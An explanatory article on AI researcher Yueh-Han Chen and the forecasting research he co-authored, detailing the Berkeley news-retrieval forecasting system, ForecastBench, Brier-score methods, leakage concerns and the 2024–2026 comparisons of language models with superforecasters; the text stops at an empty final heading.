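# Yueh-Han Chen: career and research from UC Berkeley to NYU

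## Who is Yueh-Han Chen, and what do public sources say about their career?

Yueh-Han Chen, also known as John Chen, is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who has worked at the University of California, Berkeley and New York University (NYU). They are best known for co-authoring two studies of whether language models can forecast world events. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. It can, for example, estimate the probability that a rocket will launch before the end of the month. The two studies measure how accurate such estimates are and how they compare with people's estimates.

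*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Berkeley that finds news articles and uses them to make a forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a continuing public test that uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Three of the four Berkeley authors, including Chen, worked on both projects, and Karger and colleagues reused the Berkeley system's software for finding news.

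### The name

Chen's name appears on research papers as "Chen Yueh-Han", with the surname first. On the social network Bluesky, Chen uses "John (Yueh-Han) Chen", and an account on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, uses "Yueh-Han Chen". Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist who later wrote a paper with Chen at NYU, cites their joint work under "Chen, Y. H." in *Lake CV* (Lake, 2025).

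The surname-first form causes confusion because most of the other authors on these papers put their given names first. Anyone who takes the last word of each name as the surname will file Chen under Y. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, does this on its page for *Yueh-Han, Chen*. The page is useful because it gathers seven publications from 2024 to 2026 under one author, but a search for "Chen, Y." could miss it.

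The Hugging Face account almost certainly belongs to the same person. Its owner lists language models, AI safety and forecasting as interests, and it holds a forecasting dataset of about 5,520 rows. Halawi and colleagues had 5,516 questions after filtering their data, which rounds to the same figure. A different researcher, Jonathan Chen, co-wrote the similarly titled *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*.

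### From Berkeley to New York University

The Berkeley forecasting paper is the earliest of Chen's seven publications in ML Anthology. It first came out in February 2024, when Chen was at UC Berkeley, and appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The first version of ForecastBench, released in September 2024, listed Chen at New York University.

Chen's listed affiliation changed between February and September 2024. This only roughly indicates when Chen started at NYU, because researchers sometimes keep an old institution on a paper if they did the work there, or switch to a new one soon after arriving.

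Chen's affiliation then remains NYU, appearing on papers from April and June 2025. The April paper, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), proposed a way to measure how novel a model's writing is. In May, Chen announced SAGE-Eval, a safety test written with Lake and Guy Davidson. The June paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can tell which of two research ideas will work better. ML Anthology also lists two papers on monitoring language models for harmful behaviour, one at a 2025 workshop and one at ICLR 2026. Chen is listed first on SAGE-Eval and both monitoring papers, and third on the two forecasting papers.

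Chen's Bluesky profile is the best evidence of their position. On it, Chen describes themself as a "Graduate Student Researcher" at NYU, previously at UC Berkeley. The profile's most recent dated post is from August 2025, so the description is reliable up to about then. ML Anthology lists work by Chen from 2026 but gives no employers, and where Chen works at the end of 2026 is not established.

None of the papers and profiles cited here gives Chen's degree, subject or dates of study. The term "graduate student" could mean either a master's or a doctoral student. The phrase "previously UC Berkeley" is even less specific, since it could describe an undergraduate, a master's student or a paid researcher.

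The same sources name no adviser. Jacob Steinhardt is the last author on the Berkeley paper, and machine-learning papers usually list the senior researcher last. At NYU, He He, an associate professor at the Center for Data Science, is a co-author on four of Chen's six publications from ForecastBench onward. They have collaborated closely, but professors also co-write papers with many students they do not formally supervise. Chen is not on Lake's lists of the doctoral, master's and undergraduate researchers he has supervised, which makes formal supervision by Lake less likely but does not rule it out. A May 2025 post about the novelty paper, which Chen shared, introduces Vishakh Padmakumar as a PhD student and He He as an associate professor, but gives only a username for Chen, with no title.

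### The collaborators

Steinhardt led the Berkeley side. *Fellows Community*, a page by the funder Schmidt Sciences on the researchers it supports, lists Steinhardt as an assistant professor of statistics at UC Berkeley and a 2023 early career fellow. Its list of Steinhardt's research interests includes forecasting developments in machine learning and several topics in AI safety. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile at the AI safety research programme MATS, also lists a post in electrical engineering and computer sciences and describes Steinhardt as the leader of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

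Danny Halawi and Fred Zhang were both at UC Berkeley when the first paper came out, and ForecastBench still listed both there seven months later. The bylines list institutions but not job titles, so they don't show whether either was a student at the time.

ForecastBench involved a second group, from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose address is the contact for the benchmark. Ezra Karger, the first author, worked there and at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Co-authors Houtan Bastani and Zachary Jacobs were also at the institute. Philip Tetlock, the last author, held positions at the institute and the University of Pennsylvania. He is a psychologist and the most prominent figure in the study of human forecasting. Both papers cite *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner.

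Chen is listed third on both papers but shares lead credit on each. The Berkeley paper marks Halawi, Zhang and Chen, but not Steinhardt, with an asterisk for "Joint authorship". ForecastBench marks Karger, Bastani and Chen with an asterisk for "Equal Contribution". Neither note lists individual contributions, so neither is a basis for crediting Chen personally with a particular component, such as the news search or the question database.

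### Judgmental forecasting

Both papers deal with judgmental forecasting, in which a person weighs the available evidence (history, knowledge of the field, rough estimates, intuition) and assigns a probability to an event. Halawi and colleagues contrast it with statistical forecasting, in which an analyst uses a mathematical model to extend a long series of past figures. Statistical forecasting does well when data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. Judgmental forecasting works even when there is little past data. Karger and colleagues give the example of the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, which can't be determined from a series of past figures.

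Forecasting websites turn such matters into questions with strict rules. One question in the Berkeley data asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. It opened on 17 April, the day a frozen valve stopped a launch attempt, and the background text mentioned the valve. The question would resolve to Yes only if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power before midnight, Eastern time, on 30 April. Forecasters could submit a probability until the question closed or the answer was known. Starship lifted off on 20 April, so the question resolved to Yes.

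### The Brier score

A single forecast of this kind is hard to call right or wrong. Someone who gave Starship an 80% chance was not wrong to leave 20% for another failed attempt. Both papers therefore use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − o)²

Here f is the probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast on Starship scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the launch had slipped into May, the same forecast would have scored 0.64. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster can get that score without knowing anything about the event. Researchers then average the scores over many forecasts because a single good score may be luck.

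Squaring the difference may look arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster reports f. The event happens with probability p, at a cost of (1 − f)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, at a cost of f². The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster reports, and it is zero exactly when f equals p. The forecaster's best strategy is therefore to report the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

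If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and forecasting 100% raises it to 0.30. If the rule used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the honest forecast would average 0.42 and a forecast of 100% would average 0.30, so a forecaster who wanted to win would exaggerate. Halawi and colleagues say they want a proper rule because an improper one rewards people, or the developers of a forecasting system, for distorting their probabilities.

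Skill cannot reduce the second term, p(1 − p). Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on average for an event with a 50% chance, but less than 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. A set of easy questions will therefore produce low scores for everybody. This means Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly, and a model's score is meaningful only relative to other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

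### Crowds and superforecasters

In the Berkeley study, those other forecasters are the crowd. A site such as Metaculus combines the probabilities people submit into one running figure, the crowd forecast. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a similar combined forecast.

A crowd forecast is hard to match, partly because of how averaging affects Brier scores. Suppose two people forecast the Starship launch, one at 60% and the other at 100%. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08. The average of their forecasts is 80%, which scores 0.04. Because the penalty is squared, the averaged forecast never scores worse than the group's average score, though it can score worse than the best member, as it does here. Real crowds seem to do even better than this arithmetic guarantees. Halawi and colleagues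 cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combination of all its forecasters consistently beat combinations of only the top five, ten or thirty, ranked by past scores. A model that matches the crowd has therefore done better than an ordinary participant.

Superforecasters are people chosen for their strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench gives them the same questions as the models and takes the median of their answers. It separately surveys members of the public, most of whom have little or no forecasting experience. In the first round, Karger and colleagues found that the best models were about as accurate as the public's median forecast and clearly less accurate than the superforecasters'.

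## How did the Berkeley forecasting system work, and how close did it come to human forecasters?

The Berkeley system searched for news about a question, gave summaries to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and combined six of their forecasts into one. Its accuracy was about halfway between that of the best unaided language model and that of the crowd of human forecasters. In the main test by Halawi and colleagues, the unaided model had a Brier score of 0.208, the system 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, where lower is better. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones it used.

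### The questions

The team collected 48,754 questions from five platforms: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. Many were useless for research, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?" The team used GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, to flag these, then looked for others by hand. They also removed Manifold and Polymarket questions that had attracted few forecasts or little trading. Finally, they kept only yes-or-no questions, which left 5,516.

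The team then split the questions by date. Every language model has a knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. The latest cut-off among the models in the system was April 2023. All 914 test questions opened in June 2023 or later, so the answers should not have been in the models' training data. The other questions had all resolved before June. They used 3,762 of these for training and 840 to choose the system's settings, a step called validation.

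The conference version by Halawi and colleagues gives the raw total as 50,343, but its breakdown by question type still adds up to 48,754. The raw file on Chen's Hugging Face account has about 50,300 rows, which fits the total of 50,343.

Before building the system, the team gave the test questions to 14 language models without any news. Most scored about 0.25 or worse, no better than answering 50% every time. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 models and Anthropic's Claude 2 models did clearly better.

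### From question to forecast

The system starts by writing search queries. When the team simply asked a model for queries, it tended to miss less obvious influences on the outcome, so they added a second prompt that makes the model break the question into sub-questions first. For an election, the simple prompt leads to searches for polls, while the sub-questions lead to searches about campaign finances, the economy and geopolitical events. The system uses the queries from both prompts.

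The system sends the queries to two news services, Google News and NewsCatcher, and takes the top ten articles for each query from each service. Many of these are irrelevant, so it uses GPT-3.5 to rate each article's relevance from 1 to 6 and discards those rated 3 or lower. It gives GPT-3.5 only the headline and the first 250 words, which costs about 70% less than rating whole articles. In a check on 169 articles, the filter kept 73% of those that GPT-4 rated relevant based on the full text, and about a third of the articles it kept were not relevant.

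GPT-3.5 then condenses each remaining article to 100 words or fewer, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting models. The best prompt takes GPT-4 through a fixed series of steps:

1. Restate the question in more detail.
2. List reasons for No and for Yes, and rate the strength of each.
3. Weigh the reasons and give an initial probability.
4. Consider whether that probability is too confident or too cautious, and how often such events usually happen.
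5. Give a final probability.

The system collects six forecasts in this way. Three come from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, each with a different prompt. The other three come from an older version of GPT-4 that the team had fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples chosen for this task.

The final forecast is a kind of trimmed mean, an average that limits the effect of extreme values. A trimmed mean usually drops those values, but the team had only six forecasts, so it halved the weight of the one furthest from the median and shared the other half among the remaining five. For forecasts of 10%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 60%, the ordinary average is 22%, while the team's method gives about 18%. Combining forecasts helped only slightly. On the validation questions, single forecasts averaged 0.1676, the ordinary average scored 0.1656 and the trimmed mean scored 0.1649.

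### Choosing the dates

The team tested the system with a backtest, a test on events already decided, in which the model receives only information from before the outcome. For each question they chose up to five past dates and let the system search only for articles published between the question's opening and that date. They calculated the dates with this formula, where k runs from 1 to 5:

retrieval date = begin date + (close date − begin date − 1)^(k/5)

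The average question was open for about 70 days. For a question of that length, the formula gives 69^(k/5), or about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The dates cluster near the start because forecasters are often most active then. If the question resolves on day 42, the average, the team drops the forecast for day 69. They average the scores within each question, then across questions.

With the team's formula, every 70-day question that is still open on day 5 gets a forecast that day, whatever happens later. Spacing the five dates evenly between a question's opening and its resolution would give every question five forecasts, but it would also cause leakage, because the dates would give the model information about the outcome. For example, a question that asks whether something will happen within 70 days can resolve early only if the event happens. If the event happens on day 10, the five dates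 fall on days 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If it never happens, they fall on days 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70. A forecaster who knew the method and received the question on day 4 could therefore work out that the answer was Yes.

When choosing the system's settings, the team set the date halfway between each validation question's opening and its resolution instead of using the formula. This may have influenced which prompts they chose, but the test scores are based on dates set by the formula.

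### Learning from forecasts that beat the crowd

Fine-tuning needs examples of good reasoning, but people rarely write down detailed reasons for their forecasts, so the team had language models produce the examples. For each training question and date, they generated 16 forecasts with written reasons, using two sets of articles, four prompts and two models (GPT-4 and Claude 2.1). They kept only forecasts with a better Brier score than the crowd's.

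Selecting forecasts in this way can teach a model to be overconfident. A forecast beats the crowd on a single question by being closer to what happened, so the selection favours bold forecasts, including lucky ones. The team limited this effect by discarding any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. They also trained the model to give the average of the selected forecast and the crowd's.

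For example, suppose the crowd gave an event a 70% chance and it happened. A forecast of 60% is worse than the crowd's, so the team discards it. A forecast of 90% is better, but too far from 70%. A forecast of 80% passes both tests, and the team trains the model to answer 75%.

Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed, but the team could afford to use only the 6,000 most recent. They left the step-by-step instructions out of these examples, so the fine-tuned model learned to reason this way without them.

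### The results

The table gives the test results from Halawi and colleagues as Brier scores. The last column combines the system's forecast with the crowd's, weighting them equally except in the row for all forecasts, where the crowd's has four times the weight.

| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
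| First three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The system's forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 71.5% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the crowd's. This accuracy measure doesn't account for confidence, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same.

Most of the improvement came from access to news. The system's score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186 without fine-tuning, and to 0.206 without fine-tuning or news. The best unaided model scored 0.208, so the elaborate prompts did little on their own. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was almost as accurate as the fine-tuned GPT-4 (0.183 against 0.182).

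The system did worst relative to the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. One question asked whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the US House, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. On 30 November, articles in the system's search results said he had not announced a resignation. The crowd was down to 1%, but the fine-tuned model still answered 20%. McCarthy did not resign by the deadline, so the model's forecast scored 0.04 and the crowd's 0.0001.

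Halawi and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to be cautious, made the system hedge. They did not test this, and in the conference version they call it only a possible cause. When they presented the work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that the model had not understood that time had nearly run out. Halawi and colleagues called this a good point and warned against drawing strong conclusions from hand-picked examples.

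### Does the title hold up?

The system closed about half the gap between the best unaided model and the crowd, so "approaching" is a fair word for the overall result. According to the abstract, the system also surpasses the crowd "in some settings". That claim depends mainly on the last row of the table, where the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247.

This row covers only 22% of the forecasts. The team chose the three conditions using the validation questions, so it did not search the test results for a subset where the system won. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 on these questions, so the scores in this row show that neither the system nor the crowd could predict much. The system's winning margin was also small, at just over 1.5 standard errors, when researchers usually look for about two. The team notes that its standard errors are probably too low, because it calculated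 them as if the forecasts were independent.

Using the system selectively also requires a crowd forecast, because one condition is that the crowd's forecast falls between 30% and 70%. The condition about articles didn't help on the test questions, where the system trailed the crowd by slightly more than usual when it had at least five articles. On the validation questions, it had beaten the crowd when it found many articles.

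The combined forecast may be the more useful result. Adding the system's forecasts improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146, which suggests that the system contributed something the crowd had missed. The improvement is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, criticised the paper's presentation in its 2024 article *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which declares this conflict of interest. FutureSearch called the paper by far the best of the four it reviewed but considered the title and conclusions misleading. It pointed out that Halawi and colleagues describe a difference of 0.02 as "a large margin" when comparing models with guesswork, yet present a gap of 0.03 to the crowd as near-human performance.

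That criticism is right about the numbers. Whether the system was "human-level" also depends on which humans it is compared with. FutureSearch's standard is the crowd, which is harder to match than a typical forecaster. Halawi and colleagues did not compare the system with individual forecasters, so their results can't show whether it matched a typical one. FutureSearch was fairly confident that the AI forecasters of the time could beat average human forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any was close to the crowd.

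### Could the answers have leaked?

The system's score is reliable only if the models had no information from after each simulated forecast date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that backtests often fail to ensure this, citing the Berkeley paper as one example. Such leakage would inflate the system's score but not the crowd's, because the crowd made its forecasts before the outcomes were known.

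One risk is that a model knows about events after its stated cut-off. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cut-off, while the Berkeley test left only about one. Halawi and colleagues checked for this by asking the models about 20 major events from June to September 2023, and the models either said they didn't know or made up an answer. That is reassuring, but direct questions can miss hidden knowledge. Paleka and colleagues found that a later model, GPT-4o, denied knowing of a November 2023 meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, but gave the date when told that its cut-off was in November. They add that it may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the meeting in October.

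Search is another risk, because web pages change after publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cut-off date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. In one case, a 2016 article about North Korea included a related-stories list that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, a model's score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages that leaked important information (lower is better).

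Those figures are for general web search, so they don't measure leakage in the Berkeley system. Halawi and colleagues searched news services, and Paleka and colleagues recommend news sources with reliable dates as one way to reduce leakage. When a question's background text contained links, the Berkeley system opened only those to approved news sites and rejected articles with a missing or late date. These measures don't catch articles that a newspaper has quietly updated. They also don't correct the ranking of results, since a modern search engine may favour old articles about things that later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

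El Lahib and colleagues also found that clean pages barely helped their model, which scored 0.244 with no pages. News improved the Berkeley system by 0.020, perhaps because some of its articles leaked, or perhaps because it could read more recent news. El Lahib and colleagues set their cut-off at the day each question opened, while the Berkeley system, like human forecasters, could read news published in the following days and weeks.

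The Berkeley design does not deal with what Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. The dataset includes questions with distant deadlines that resolved early, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve years ahead of its deadline only if the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues count at least 3.8% of the dataset as having resolved early in this way. The prompts gave the simulated date as today's date, so they did not directly reveal that the questions had already resolved. But the training questions had the same bias, so fine-tuning could have taught the model to predict Yes when a deadline was far away.

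A model can also appear to match human forecasters by copying their forecasts. The prompts did not include the crowd's forecast, but the team does not report checking for news articles that quoted prediction-market prices.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower the scores. The system's hedging is some evidence against widespread leakage, because a model that often saw the answers would probably not have hedged so much. Even so, the true gap between the system and the crowd could be larger than 0.03. Some later backtests avoid live search. FutureSearch's *BTF-2 dataset release*, for example, provides 1,417 questions from late 2025 with enough research to forecast them without the web.

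### Later systems

Projects other than ForecastBench also built on the Berkeley system. getdatachimp's *AI Superforecaster*, a GitHub project, implements the full design as open-source code. Later in 2024, three other Berkeley researchers, Hsieh, Fu and Chen, tried to improve on the Berkeley system in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*. They thank Steinhardt's forecasting class for inspiration. They kept the news search and the averaging of several forecasts, but dropped the fine-tuning and the fixed series of reasoning steps. In their system, one model plans the work and calls on others to search Google or run calculations, so it can search again after seeing the first results.

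They also ran the Berkeley method with the newer GPT-4o. On 201 Manifold questions from April 2024, GPT-4o alone scored 0.210, the Berkeley method 0.177, their own system 0.169 and the crowd 0.172. The Berkeley method improved GPT-4o by about as much as it had improved the original model.

Neither system's result shows that AI had caught up with good human forecasters. Manifold's crowd is fairly easy to match, and the system in the original Berkeley test was only 0.019 behind it, compared with 0.030 on Metaculus. FutureSearch also objects that Hsieh and colleagues took the crowd's forecasts on 15 April but ran their models at an unspecified later date, relying on Google's date filter to keep out newer information.

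Halawi and colleagues avoided training directly on outcomes because they thought it could make a model's probabilities less reliable. According to *OracleProto* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, Turtel and colleagues (2025) later did train on outcomes. They used reinforcement learning on prediction-market questions and their results, rewarding the model for better forecasts.

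## What is ForecastBench, and what has it shown since 2024?

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how well AI systems and people predict events whose outcomes are not yet known. Superforecasters clearly won the first round, in July 2024. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, thought the best AI systems had probably caught up. But superforecasters had not taken part since 2024, so the institute was comparing new systems with the superforecasters' answers to different questions from two years earlier.

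### Why only undecided events?

Karger and colleagues wanted to rule out the leakage that can distort backtests. They also thought a fixed set of past questions would soon go out of date. The Berkeley test questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and by the time ForecastBench launched, the newest models had been trained on data from after those dates. Their other concern was that developers gain financially from high scores and could tune their models to a fixed test in subtle ways that are hard to detect.

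Nobody, including the people who run the test, knows the answers to questions about undecided events. The drawback is that scoring must wait for the outcomes. The longest forecasts from the first round cover ten years, so their final scores will not be available until 2034.

### How it worked at launch

Every night, software added questions from nine sources to a question bank. Four were the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose questions are called market questions. The other five were Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, and ACLED, which tracks conflicts and protests. The software used templates to turn data from these five into dataset questions, such as whether the monthly number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10% by a given date. The bank held 6,435 questions at launch.

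Every two weeks the organisers drew 1,000 questions for the models, half about single events and half about pairs. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that neither would, that only the first would, and that only the second would. Models also had to forecast each dataset question for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead, but forecast only the final outcome of a market question. A pair of dataset questions therefore needed 32 forecasts, and a whole round about 11,250, according to Karger and colleagues' conference slides. Developers had 24 hours to submit them, which made answering by hand impractical.

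Market questions can stay open for years, so the organisers scored them provisionally against the platform's latest crowd forecast. If a model forecast 70% and the crowd forecast was later 60%, the provisional score was (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. Once the question resolved, the score became 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not. If the crowd's 60% was the true probability, the final score would average 0.25. Provisional scores therefore tend to look much better than final ones, and they favour forecasts close to the crowd's.

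### The first results

Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person spent about an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200, each about a single event. The 39 superforecasters had nine days and also started with 20 questions each. About halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received about 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters, and the researchers scored each group's median.

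They compared these medians with forecasts from 17 models, using several prompts for each. Some prompts asked only for a probability, while others used the step-by-step instructions from the Berkeley system. Some also included articles from the Berkeley news search, the crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline, or both. The table gives the main results as Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
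|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The overall score is the average of the scores on the two question types. For the superforecasters, it is (0.118 + 0.074) / 2, or 0.096. Their lead over both the public and the best model was statistically significant.

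The two types count equally, although these results cover 422 forecasts on dataset questions and only 76 on market questions. Each market forecast therefore counts more than five times as much as a dataset forecast. This weighting put the public in second place, ahead of Claude. A plain average of all 498 forecasts would put Claude second at about 0.133 and the public third at 0.143, with the superforecasters still first at 0.111.

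Claude's score was slightly worse with both news articles and the crowd forecast (0.127) than with the crowd forecast alone (0.122). In the Berkeley test, most of the improvement had come from news. Leaked answers in the Berkeley articles could explain the difference, but the models and questions had also changed, and the crowd forecast may already have reflected the news.

The models did especially badly on pairs. On a set that mixed single events and pairs, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. Neither human group had forecast the pairs, so Karger and colleagues calculated their answers by treating the two events as independent. The models did worse than this method, which ignores any connection between the events. For example, someone who gave a recession a 40% chance and a record high for US shares a 30% chance would get 12% for both, even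 though a recession makes a record less likely.

### How the scoring changed

In the first round, the people and models could be compared on the same questions. Later models faced new questions, which might have been easier, so the institute adopted a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced this score in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025.

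On market questions, the adjustment compares a forecaster with the market. Dominus (2026) worked through the superforecasters' score in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public data. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, which was 0.0173 better than the market price's 0.1003. The market's average score across the whole question pool was 0.0769, and subtracting 0.0173 gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.0596.

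Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. It relies on different forecasters answering some of the same questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, for instance, had no questions in common, so the statistical model compares them indirectly, using other language models that link the two sets of questions.

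The October update also split the leaderboard into a baseline leaderboard, for models without tools or crowd forecasts, and a tournament leaderboard, which provides the crowd forecast and allows any method. New entries appear after 50 days, so that enough questions can resolve. Each round now has 500 questions, 250 of each type.

In March 2026 the institute changed the scale as well. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

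Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A higher index is now better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. An index of 70% does not mean that a forecaster got 70% of the questions right.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question it depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. The rankings are unaffected, because the index only converts each forecaster's average Brier score to another scale.

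Scores from different dates aren't comparable, though. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The market's average error had risen as more questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the best model was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. But part of GPT-4.5's score came from copying the market prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that its market forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

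Outside teams soon did better. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI and the forecasting company Cassi had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. xAI used a preview of its Grok 4.20 model with search and programming tools, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system was closer to the Berkeley design because it wrote sub-questions, searched for recent information, filtered the results and combined forecasts from several models. It then compared its answer with the market price and reconsidered if the two were far apart.

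In March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to May 2028. Only four months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions.

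The institute tested whether the best systems' overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity but does not prove it, because a test with wide margins of error can miss a real difference. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time.

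It also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but only one remained by mid-April. The institute, however, says its own analysis suggests that the early rankings are fairly stable.

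The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

### Is the comparison fair?

The main critic has been Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Some of its objections are still strong. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity announcement, mainly criticizes the comparison of improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. New human forecasts would fix it, though Good Judgment argues that if the old design is repeated, those forecasts will become outdated too.

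Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and could hardly update their forecasts. The claim that they worked alone is overstated, since Karger and colleagues let them discuss the questions for about half of the nine days. The complaint about updating is fair, because they could not revise their forecasts after the deadline, but neither could the AI systems. The groups were also small, since Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the benchmark's average. Larger groups usually produce better medians.

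A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared one model with a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This put the models at a disadvantage in 2024 and 2025, but it matters less for systems like Cassi's, which combine several forecasts.

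The choice of questions is harder to settle. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An AI system that does well on such questions may still be weak at forecasting a new political crisis with little data.

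Another concern is that models can score well by copying the market price, as GPT-4.5 had done. On market questions, the institute's own models averaged an index of 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Dominus calculated that submitting the price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. About three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher. Cassi scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who also had the price, scored 75.6.

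Dominus then tested 527 forecasters against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus concludes that no forecaster reliably beat the price in its prompt. But the test used the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due. That price was more accurate (0.077 against 0.084), which made the test harder than the conclusion suggests.

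Without the correction, both Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus considers these two results meaningful because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention for its high score on much the same data. Either way, the finding does not contradict parity, since two forecasters can match each other without either beating the market.

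### Evidence from Metaculus

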